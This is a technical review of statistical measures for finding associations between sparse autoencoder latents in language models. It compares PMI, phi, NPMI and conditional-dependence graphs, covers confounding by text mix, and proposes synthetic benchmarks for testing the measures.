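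The evidence for the groups comes from other checks. The main groups for China were identical in prompts about its capital and its currency, and the "language" groups for China and Nigeria differed by only a few connections. For two of the three tasks, the researchers kept only what recurred across prompts. When they switched groups off, typically only two or three per prompt had a large effect on the model's predictions, as one would expect if many of the others were by-products of the method. Finally, they used the groups to steer the model on prompts with different wording. On questions about countries, changing the country succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 83% when they intervened on only the most influential latent.

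These tests support the groups that passed them, but they don't show that the latents in a group fire together in ordinary text. They also don't show that each connection is real, since a group can steer the model even if some of its members do nothing. The study covered only 10 countries, 11 English words and 8 verbs, and the researchers chose the final groups partly by hand. Steering worked much less well for verbs, where changing the verb succeeded in 48% of cases and changing the relation to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never succeeded. The researchers used co-firing to propose candidates and interventions to test them, and a few prompts can be enough for that, but measuring how often two latents fire together would take millions of tokens.

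## Can a third latent or the mix of texts explain why two latents fire together?

Two latents can pass every test against chance without being directly linked, because both may depend on something else. Suppose latent k fires on 10,000 of 1,000,000 tokens, all in legal text. Latents i and j respond to two unrelated aspects of legal writing. Each fires on half of k's tokens, independently of the other within those tokens, and nowhere else.

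| Tokens | Number | i fires | j fires | Both fire | Expected count | Phi | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 25 | 0.50 | 6.6 |
| Where k fires | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Where k is silent | 990,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Over the whole sample, i and j look strongly associated. Their log-likelihood ratio is about 21,000, far above the cut-off of 41 for a dictionary with 302 million pairs, and more text would raise it. But among the tokens where k fires, i and j fire together exactly as often as independent latents would. Knowing that i fires helps predict j only because it shows that the token is in legal text.

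PMI here depends only on k's firing rate, q. If i and j fire on shares a and b of k's tokens, their joint firing rate is qab and the product of their own rates is q²ab. The ratio is 1/q, whatever a and b are. If i and j each fired on only 10% of k's tokens, PMI would still be 6.6 bits, although phi would drop to 0.10. PMI is higher when k is rarer, so ranking by PMI tends to favour pairs that share a rare context.

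### Code and prose

The mix of texts in a corpus can have the same effect. Suppose 100,000 of a million tokens are code and the rest are prose. Two latents each fire on 10% of the code tokens and 0.1% of the prose tokens, independently within each type of text. The joint counts are averages.

| Text | Tokens | i fires | j fires | Both fire | Expected count | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
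| Code | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Prose | 900,000 | 900 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,900 | 10,900 | 1,001 | 119 | 3.1 |

PMI over the whole corpus is just above the 3 bits that Church and Hanks found interesting for words, although the two latents are not associated within either type of text. PMI also depends on the mix of texts, and would be about 1 bit for the same two latents if half of the tokens were code.

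A mixed corpus can also hide a real association. Replace j with a latent that fires on 10% of prose tokens and 0.1% of code tokens, and suppose that in each type of text it fires together with i five times as often as expected by chance. The two latents fire together on 50 code tokens and 450 prose tokens. Over the whole corpus, their expected count is 982, so 500 joint firings look like a negative association, with a PMI of −1 bit. The PMI is +2.3 bits within code and within prose.

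The remedy is to compute the measure separately for each type of text. To get a single overall value, a researcher can add up the expected co-firing counts from each type and compare the sum with the actual total. In the table, both are 1,000.9, so PMI is 0. This correction takes almost no extra compute if the corpus records where each document came from.

Another option is to use only one kind of text, as *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* does with its biology textbook. But a textbook also mixes subjects, and two latents may fire together only because both are common in the chapter on genetics. Splitting the text more finely removes more of these effects but leaves fewer firings in each part.

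Counting separately within each type of text may also remove the pattern the researcher is looking for. Li and colleagues wanted to find groups of latents that are active in the same kind of document, and their mathematics and code cluster would probably have been much weaker if they had counted within mathematics and within code. Separate counts help when the researcher wants to know whether two latents are linked by more than the kind of text in which they appear.

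### Conditional dependence

Two latents are conditionally dependent if one still helps predict the other once we know the activity of the remaining latents. In the legal example, i and j are associated but conditionally independent given k. *A Bayesian framework with adaptive elastic nets* (2026), a statistics paper on estimating networks of conditional dependence, studies conditional correlations because ordinary ones may only reflect indirect links through other variables.

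For three latents, the partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that runs through the third:

r_ij·k = (r_ij − r_ik r_jk) / √( (1 − r_ik²)(1 − r_jk²) )

In the legal example, k has a phi of 0.705 with each of the other two latents. The product of these two phis is 0.497, which equals the phi between i and j, so the partial correlation between i and j given k is 0.

To control for all other latents at once, statisticians invert the covariance matrix. If the variables follow a joint normal distribution, a zero in the inverse means that two variables are independent given all the others. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the covariance matrix has about 17 billion entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more observations than latents.

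Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann published a way around this in 2006. It replaces the inversion with one regression per variable, so each latent i gets weights β_ij that predict its activation from the others. The weights minimise

Σ_t ( x_ti − Σ_j β_ij x_tj )² + γ Σ_j |β_ij|

The first part is the prediction error. The second is the LASSO penalty, which grows with the size of every weight and sets a weight to exactly zero if it improves the prediction too little. The latents with non-zero weights are i's neighbours in the graph. This procedure is called nodewise LASSO. *Enhancing comorbidity network inference with risk-enriched health trajectories embedding* (2026) uses it to link diseases and chooses the penalty γ by cross-validation. It fits the regression on nine tenths of the data, measures the error on the remaining tenth, and repeats this for each tenth.

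In the legal example, if we predict i from j alone, without a penalty, j gets a weight of 0.5. If we add k as a predictor, k gets a weight of 0.5 and j gets 0. With predictors on a common scale, a larger penalty γ shrinks k's weight, but j's weight stays at 0.

### When conditioning creates a link

Controlling for a third latent can also produce an association where there was none. Suppose i and j fire independently, each on 10,000 of a million tokens, so they fire together on about 100. Latent k fires wherever at least one of them does, like the "Life" latent that Balcells and colleagues found, so k fires on 19,900 tokens. Phi between i and j is 0 over all tokens but −0.99 over the tokens where k fires, because if k fires and i does not, j must be firing.

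Two latents for special cases of a general concept could show a strong negative link once a regression includes the latent for the general concept. That link describes the statistical relationship among the three latents and does not mean that one special case suppresses the other. Researchers can't tell from co-firing data alone which latents to control for, and a link measured with controls is no more proof of causal influence than one measured without them.

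### A graph of 131,072 latents

The LessWrong post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* applies nodewise LASSO to an SAE from Gemma Scope for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B, with about 131,000 latents. The text comes from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and about 134 latents are active on an average token. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run random passages through the SAE and record 200 activation samples per latent.
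2. Correlate the latents and convert each correlation to a Fisher z-score, a scale on which the sampling noise is about the same for weak and strong correlations. Use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to drop those that could be chance, then keep each latent's strongest candidates.
3. Regress each latent on its candidates with LASSO, after trying a range of penalties.
4. Keep a link only if each latent selects the other.
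5. Repeat all this on 30 random samples. For each, also run a copy in which the activations of every latent are shuffled separately.
6. Keep the links that recur across samples more often than the shuffled copies would produce.

The requirement in step 4 is strict and could remove some of the links that conditional probabilities are good at finding. For example, a latent for animals may have a hundred special cases, such as sheep, that each account for about 1% of its firings. The regression for the sheep latent may select the animal latent, while the regression for the animal latent drops the sheep latent because its contribution is too small.

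The post estimates the share of false links by dividing the number expected from the shuffled copies by the number in the real data:

| Samples in which a link appears, at least | Links found | Expected by chance | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| 5 | 15,165 | 1 | 0.007% |
| 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,389 | 0 | 0 |
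| 30 | 302 | 0 | 0 |

Almost all links that appear in a single sample could be due to chance, so one run would be nearly useless. Requiring a link to appear in at least two samples removes 99% of the chance links but keeps more than a quarter of the links in the real data. This leaves 57,047 links among about 8.6 billion possible pairs, or less than one per latent.

These false shares are probably too low, because separate shuffling removes the bursts and the uneven number of active latents per token. Each sample also has only one shuffled copy. The null model overpredicts the number of links that appear exactly once, at about 194,000 compared with about 148,000 in the real data.

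Only 302 links, between 227 latents, appeared in all 30 samples. Many formed tiny groups, mostly of near-duplicate latents with similar directions, which the author set aside. The medium-sized groups made sense on inspection. One had nine latents for possessive pronouns and their contexts, another had nine for forms of "to be" with some description, and a third had seven for "which", "who" or "that" before a verb. The largest group, with 98 latents, split into less tidy communities, some of which mixed technical jargon, legal language and code.

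The author describes the surviving groups as mostly "linguistic backbone". Grammar occurs in every passage, so links between grammatical latents have the best chance of appearing in all 30 samples. Links between latents for rare topics may be equally real, but they can appear only in samples that contain those topics. LASSO also tends to pick only one of several near-duplicate latents, and may pick a different one in each sample. Requiring a link to appear in all 30 samples therefore favours common latents without near-duplicates.

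### What the graph can miss

The inverse covariance matrix identifies conditional independence exactly only for normally distributed data. SAE activations are far from normal, since nearly all of them are zero, and the author says that the result is not a true conditional-dependence graph. In an invented example, latents k and l each fire on 10,000 tokens and share 5,000. Latents i and j each fire on half of the shared tokens, independently, and nowhere else. Once we know whether k and l both fire, knowing whether i fires doesn't help predict j. But a linear regression can only add the contributions of k and l, so it can't represent whether both fire. Controlling for k and l therefore lowers the correlation between i and j from 0.50 to 0.25 instead of to 0, and LASSO may keep the link.

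The graph also depends on the screening step, because a regression can only control for latents that it includes. If one latent accounts for the whole correlation between i and j, as in the legal example, it correlates with each of them at least as strongly as they do with each other, so a ranking by correlation keeps it. Screening is more likely to miss several latents that together cause the correlation. For example, four mutually uncorrelated latents that each correlate at 0.3 with both i and j can produce a correlation of 0.36 between i and j, so a short candidate list might include j and none of the four.

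Screening can also exclude a real link that becomes visible only after controlling for other latents. *Considering causality in the construction of molecular signatures of lifestyle exposures* (2026) gives a simulated example from medicine, where LASSO selects molecules related to an exposure such as smoking. The correct selection has 11 molecules without screening, but only five if the regression is limited to molecules individually associated with the exposure. *Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026), which concerns protein networks, offers a partial safeguard. Its optional screen keeps every pair that earlier biological knowledge supports, however weak the correlation. For latents, similar decoder directions could replace the biological knowledge.

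Some common causes have no latent that reliably fires for them. A dictionary may lack a latent for a particular website's layout, or absorption may stop a general latent from firing where it should. *Glyph* (2026) builds a graph of concepts that a model learned from clinical data and adds age, sex, smoking, heavy drinking and body mass index as extra nodes to account for common causes. A graph of latents could include the type of text as an extra node.

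Resampling does not solve this problem. All 30 samples come from FineWeb, so a link that exists only because of FineWeb's mix of pages could appear in all of them. The author also notes that stability under resampling is not evidence that the latents faithfully represent what the model does.

### Two corpora

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, applies a similar method to two corpora, FineWeb and WMDP-bio (biology material from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge). It also uses Gemma Scope SAEs, nodewise LASSO, resampling and a null model, but it screens candidates by their support (normally the set of tokens on which a latent fires) rather than by correlation. The resulting graphs are sparse, stable under resampling and divided into modules, and many neighbouring latents have related meanings.

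Neither raw activation correlations nor the similarity of decoder directions explains the graphs well. The forum post had already found that the strength of a link was only weakly related to the similarity of directions, and that the relation varied a lot. It had also warned that its graph was a refinement of the correlations used for screening. The later finding that raw correlations explain the graphs poorly suggests that conditional dependence does more than pick out the strongest correlations. Some mismatch would arise anyway, because LASSO drops correlated candidates that add little to a prediction, including near-duplicates that a researcher may want to keep.

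The graphs for the two corpora share only part of their structure. A link that appears in both is harder to attribute to one corpus's mix of texts. A link that appears only in WMDP-bio may reflect that corpus's mix, or it may join two biology latents that seldom fire on ordinary web pages. Counting their firings in a second collection of biology texts would help distinguish these cases.

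## Which measures have done best in tests on real dictionaries?

Three studies have computed several measures on the same real dictionary, and each judged them by a different criterion. Li and colleagues looked for the measure that agrees best with the directions of the latents, and Jiang and colleagues looked for the one that gives the clearest cut-off. Balcells and colleagues checked how well a score predicts the effect of switching a latent off. No measure was tested in all three studies.

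### Groups of latents and their directions

Li and colleagues computed five measures from their block counts for the 16,384 latents in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B: simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi. For each measure they ran spectral clustering, which sorts items into a chosen number of groups and tends to put pairs with high scores in the same group. The clustering used only the firings, not the latents' directions.

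When the researchers used phi to split the dictionary into two groups, one contained latents for code and mathematics and the other contained latents for English text. With three groups, the English latents split into one group for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and one for long scientific papers. To describe the groups, the researchers ran 10,000 documents from the Pile through the model and recorded which group had the largest share of its latents firing in each block. They then used the Pile's source labels to see which kinds of text activated each group.

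All five measures found the code-and-mathematics group, so that result does not depend on the statistic. To rank the measures, the researchers ran two tests against the decoder directions:

1. They clustered the latents a second time, using only the cosine similarity of their directions, and compared the two groupings by adjusted mutual information. This is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only as much as chance would produce.
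2. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict a latent's co-firing group from its direction. They trained it on 80% of the latents and measured its accuracy on the other 20%, giving every group equal weight.

Phi did best on both tests. The paper also reports that phi's result was 954 standard deviations from chance on the first test, where chance means shuffled labels for the direction clusters, and 74 on the second, where chance means random directions in place of the real ones. These figures show that co-firing and direction are related, but not how far phi was ahead of Jaccard or Dice.

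Agreement 954 standard deviations above chance can still be weak, because with 16,384 latents the agreement between two unrelated groupings hardly varies. If both groupings had two equal groups, 954 standard deviations would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of about 0.06. With ten equal groups, it would be about 0.16.

The choice of 256-token blocks probably helped phi, because blocks that long inflate the Jaccard, Dice and overlap scores of common latents. Two unrelated latents that each appear in 90% of blocks have a Jaccard index of 0.82, while two related latents that each appear in 10% of blocks and share four fifths of those blocks have an index of only 0.67. Phi is 0 for the unrelated pair and 0.78 for the related pair. Clusters built on the Jaccard index would tend to collect common latents, whatever their subject. In same-token counts, where most latents are rare, phi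 and Dice are much closer, and the ranking of the measures might not hold.

### Should co-firing match geometry?

Decoder directions are convenient for testing co-firing measures because they need no labels and aren't computed from co-firing counts. Agreement between the two is therefore some evidence that both reflect the same concepts. But a good co-firing measure should reflect how often latents fire together, and latents with similar directions don't always do so. Clarke and colleagues found a latent for "one" in Gemma 2 2B that points in nearly the same direction as the latents for other number words but seldom fires with them. A measure that correctly gives these pairs a low score is penalized for it in both of Li and colleagues' tests.

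Absorption causes the same problem, because it removes joint firings while making the two latents' directions more alike.

Using the similarity of latents' directions as the yardstick may also be circular. In the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, stronger correlations between artificial concepts let most SAEs reconstruct activations better, while their latents became slightly worse at detecting single concepts. The paper attributes this to SAEs mixing correlated concepts into one latent. If real SAEs do this, two latents may have similar directions partly because their concepts occur together in the training text. A measure could then score well by detecting associations that training had already built into the directions. Phi may have an advantage that has little to do with meaning, because it is a linear correlation and SAEs minimise a squared error, which depends on linear correlations.

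How accurate decoder directions are as a yardstick also varies with the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites a comparison by David Chanin in which decoder directions and latent firings matched the true concepts best at different values of L0, so in any one SAE the directions may be more or less accurate than the firings. Li and colleagues found that a latent has a higher phi with its nearest neighbours by direction than with a randomly chosen latent, but the difference was smaller in layer 0 than in layer 12.

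Finally, the tests are coarse. Three groups of equal size would have about 5,500 latents each, and a measure can assign latents to such groups correctly while ranking individual pairs badly. The Pile's labels would have been a better test for groups of this size because they depend on neither counts nor directions, but Li and colleagues used them only to describe the groups that phi produced.

Balcells and colleagues measured how much switching off a latent in one layer changes the latents in the next, a test that doesn't use geometry. They found only a weak relation between this effect and the Pearson correlation, and advise reading their graph as mainly correlational. The test also provides little evidence about pairs within one dictionary, because latents in the same layer can't cause each other to fire.

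### Normalised PMI or conditional probability

Jiang and colleagues wanted to find surprising associations in collections of text. They used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for layer 50 of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and counted which latents fired in the same document. They considered two measures, NPMI and the larger of the two conditional probabilities, which equals the overlap coefficient.

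They saw advantages in conditional probability, which is easier to interpret and can express a one-way association such as "most text about a certain group is offensive". But it ignores how common each latent is. If just 100 of the 65,536 latents fired in nearly every document, those 100 would produce about 6.5 million high-scoring pairs.

The researchers sampled a million pairs from 5,000 documents of the Pile and plotted each measure against the similarity of the two latents' labels. They chose NPMI because more pairs had a high conditional probability than a high NPMI, which made it harder to find a cut-off for conditional probability that separated a small group of interesting pairs from the rest.

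This is a sensible practical argument, but it does not show that NPMI is more accurate. A measure that gave high scores to a handful of random pairs would also have a clean cut-off. The sample contained only about one in 2,100 of the dictionary's pairs, enough to show the shape of the distribution but including few of the strongest associations.

### Planted associations

Jiang and colleagues also tested NPMI on associations they had planted in the data. A language model wrote texts of three kinds: Croatian text with many emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The last kind contains two associations, economics with academic style and economics with conservative views. They first mixed ten such texts into 990 from the Pile, then repeated the test with 10,000 texts, of which between 0.1% and 1% were planted.

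A pair with a high NPMI and dissimilar labels counted as relevant if its labels contained certain keywords. For the Croatian texts, one label had to mention Croatian, Russian or Slavic, and the other had to mention emoticons or emojis. The method recovered the planted associations, and the share of relevant pairs among those it found rose with the number of planted texts.

The cut-off explains part of that rise. Suppose a Croatian latent fires only in the planted texts, and an emoji latent fires in all of them and in some ordinary texts. With 10,000 texts and an NPMI cut-off of 0.8, the pair passes only if the emoji latent fires in no more than this many ordinary texts:

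| Planted texts | Share of the collection | Most ordinary texts with emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 29 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 94 |
| 100 | 1% | 151 |

An emoji latent that fires in 100 ordinary texts would fail at the 0.5% level and pass at the 1% level, although the link in the planted texts is equally strong at both levels.

The SAE method was more reliable than asking a language model directly. The researchers gave a language model the same texts in ten batches of 1,000 and asked for up to ten associations per batch. With 1% planted texts, it found the baseball association in all ten batches but the Croatian one in only one. However, the researchers report the planted test with NPMI only, so it can't show whether another measure would have done better. The overlap coefficient would be 1 for every pair in the table, and phi would be between about 0.5 and 0.65 at the limits shown. Any of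 these measures could find the planted pairs, but they would differ in how many unrelated pairs scored higher, which the test does not measure. The share of relevant pairs is only a rough substitute, because the Pile has real associations of its own, which count as irrelevant here.

The dictionary can matter more than the measure. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the smaller test with SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they recovered some of the associations with a dictionary of about 65,000 latents, but with much more noise. They recovered none with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, probably because it often lacked the necessary latents. For example, none of its labels contained "Croatian" or "Slavic".

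### Checking the pairs with a language model

The third piece of evidence is the check in which a language model independently judged which documents contained each concept. Under these judgements, pairs found by the SAE method generally kept a higher NPMI than pairs proposed by a language model or pairs from a correlated topic model, an older statistical technique that infers topics from words that occur together.

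This supports the whole procedure, including the labels. It is weaker support for choosing NPMI, because the researchers used NPMI both to select the pairs and to score them. The selected pairs also had high conditional probabilities, so the two measures agree to some extent. The researchers did not test how many pairs would pass the check if selected by conditional probability instead.

The paper's results allow a small comparison on real text, because it lists both measures for the associations that the language model proposed in internet comments. Assuming a sample of 5,000 comments, the counts below reproduce the published values for two of these associations. Phi and the Jaccard index are calculated from those counts.

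| Concepts | First | Second | Both | Larger conditional probability | NPMI | Phi | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity; strong disapproval or contempt | 59 | 688 | 53 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Environmental issues; doubt or denial of scientific consensus | 41 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

Conditional probability ranks profanity and contempt first, while the other three measures rank denial of scientific consensus and environmental topics first. Both rankings are defensible. Nearly every comment with profanity expresses contempt, but so do many comments without it. Denial of scientific consensus is closely tied to environmental topics, but the evidence is six comments, and the Wilson interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 0.31 to 0.83.

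### PMI and phi have not met

Li and colleagues tested phi but not PMI or NPMI, and Jiang and colleagues tested NPMI but not phi. The overlap coefficient was the only measure tested in both studies, and in both it did worse than a measure that corrects for firing frequency. This is the most consistent result in the literature, but it comes from tests on blocks and documents, where many latents are common and the correction matters most.

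A paper from November 2026 does plot PMI against phi, but for a different kind of representation. Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, trained a network to turn each of 127,600 news items into 16 yes-or-no values, about six of which are "yes" for a typical item. All 16 are "yes" for between 34% and 40% of the items. If two values have exactly the same rate p, then

φ = p (2^PMI − 1) / (1 − p)

so phi rises whenever PMI does, and the two measures rank all pairs identically. With nearly equal rates they can hardly disagree. In an SAE dictionary, where one latent may fire thousands of times as often as another, the formula no longer holds and the rankings diverge.

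The study does show how fixing the number of active values distorts both measures. Of the 120 pairs, 77 had a negative association. Iacus and Qi point out that the fixed number can cause this by itself, so a negative value need not mean that two concepts exclude each other. If each item had exactly six "yes" values out of 16, chosen at random, every pair would have a phi of about −0.07. A TopK SAE has the same bias, but it is far smaller with thousands of latents.

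### A test with known answers

Nobody knows which latents in a real dictionary ought to be associated. Synthetic data would remove that difficulty, but no published study appears to have used it to rank the association measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial activations with known concepts, then checks whether scores on common SAE benchmarks rise and fall with the true quality of the SAEs. A similar study could check association measures against true associations.

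The generator in *SynthSAEBench* would be a good starting point. It has 16,384 artificial concepts and decides which are present in three steps:

1. It draws a random number for each concept from a normal distribution in which the numbers for different concepts are correlated.
2. A concept is present if its number exceeds a threshold, which the generator sets to give that concept its intended firing rate.
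3. For the 10,880 concepts arranged in trees, a specific concept can be present only if its parent is, and at most one of the concepts with the same parent can be present at a time.

The generator then adds the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by a random strength, to produce an activation vector. It records which concepts were present, so the true co-firing count of every pair is known. It produces about 300,000 samples a second, so 100 million take around five minutes. But the benchmark measures only how well an SAE recovers single concepts.

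The benchmark's standard settings would need changes before it could be used to rank association measures fairly. The trees contain about 29,000 nested pairs, which favours conditional probabilities. Outside the trees, the underlying correlation between two concepts is typically only about +0.05 or −0.05. Two concepts that each fire on 1% of samples and have a correlation of +0.05 occur together about 1.4 times as often as chance predicts, and their phi is 0.004. The benchmark would therefore need some strongly associated pairs that are not nested. It also lacks very rare concepts, since even the rarest fire on 0.05% of samples, or 500 times in a million. A sample of 20,000 would bring back the problem of small counts, because the rarest concepts would fire only about ten times, like the latents of pair D. Since the samples are independent, with no documents or bursts, the benchmark can't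 be used to compare counting units.

The researcher would also have to decide what counts as a strong association before scoring the measures. If the underlying correlation is 0.5, two concepts that each fire on half of the samples have a phi of 0.33 and a PMI of 0.4 bits, while two that each fire on 1% of samples have a phi of 0.12 and a PMI of 3.7 bits. The two pairs have the same underlying correlation, but phi ranks the first pair higher and PMI ranks the second higher. It would be fairer to define separate tasks, such as finding near-duplicates, nested pairs or pairs that share a topic, and to compare the measures on the same number of top-ranked pairs for each task.

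Each measure should then be tried on both the true firings and the firings of a trained SAE. Mistakes on the true firings come from the measure, and any further mistakes on the SAE's firings come from the SAE. Without this separation, the SAE's errors could hide the differences between measures. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used 3,200 artificial concepts with unequal firing rates, every type of SAE captured only the most frequent concepts. In *SynthSAEBench*, the best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97. F1 combines precision, the share of a latent's firings on which its concept is present, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires.

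These errors affect the measures differently. Suppose two rare, associated concepts each have a latent with recall R and precision P, and the latents make their mistakes independently. Then phi is multiplied by about R × P, and the ratio inside PMI is multiplied by P². With a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9, a phi of 0.50 would fall to 0.36, and PMI would fall by 0.3 bits. In *SynthSAEBench*, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so the SAE's sparsity could change which measure looks better. Absorption breaks the assumption of independent mistakes and would lower every measure.

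Matching latents to concepts is another source of error. *SynthSAEBench* recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents for its 16,384 concepts, so most concepts have no latent of their own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that recovery scores depend on the matching method. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) points out that an SAE can split one concept into several latents without changing the reconstruction, so the test would need a rule for whether two latents from the same concept count as an associated pair.

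The test should also cover several types of SAE. A measure that performs well on TopK latents may yield no links between latents in a matching-pursuit SAE, as the empty graphs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* suggest.
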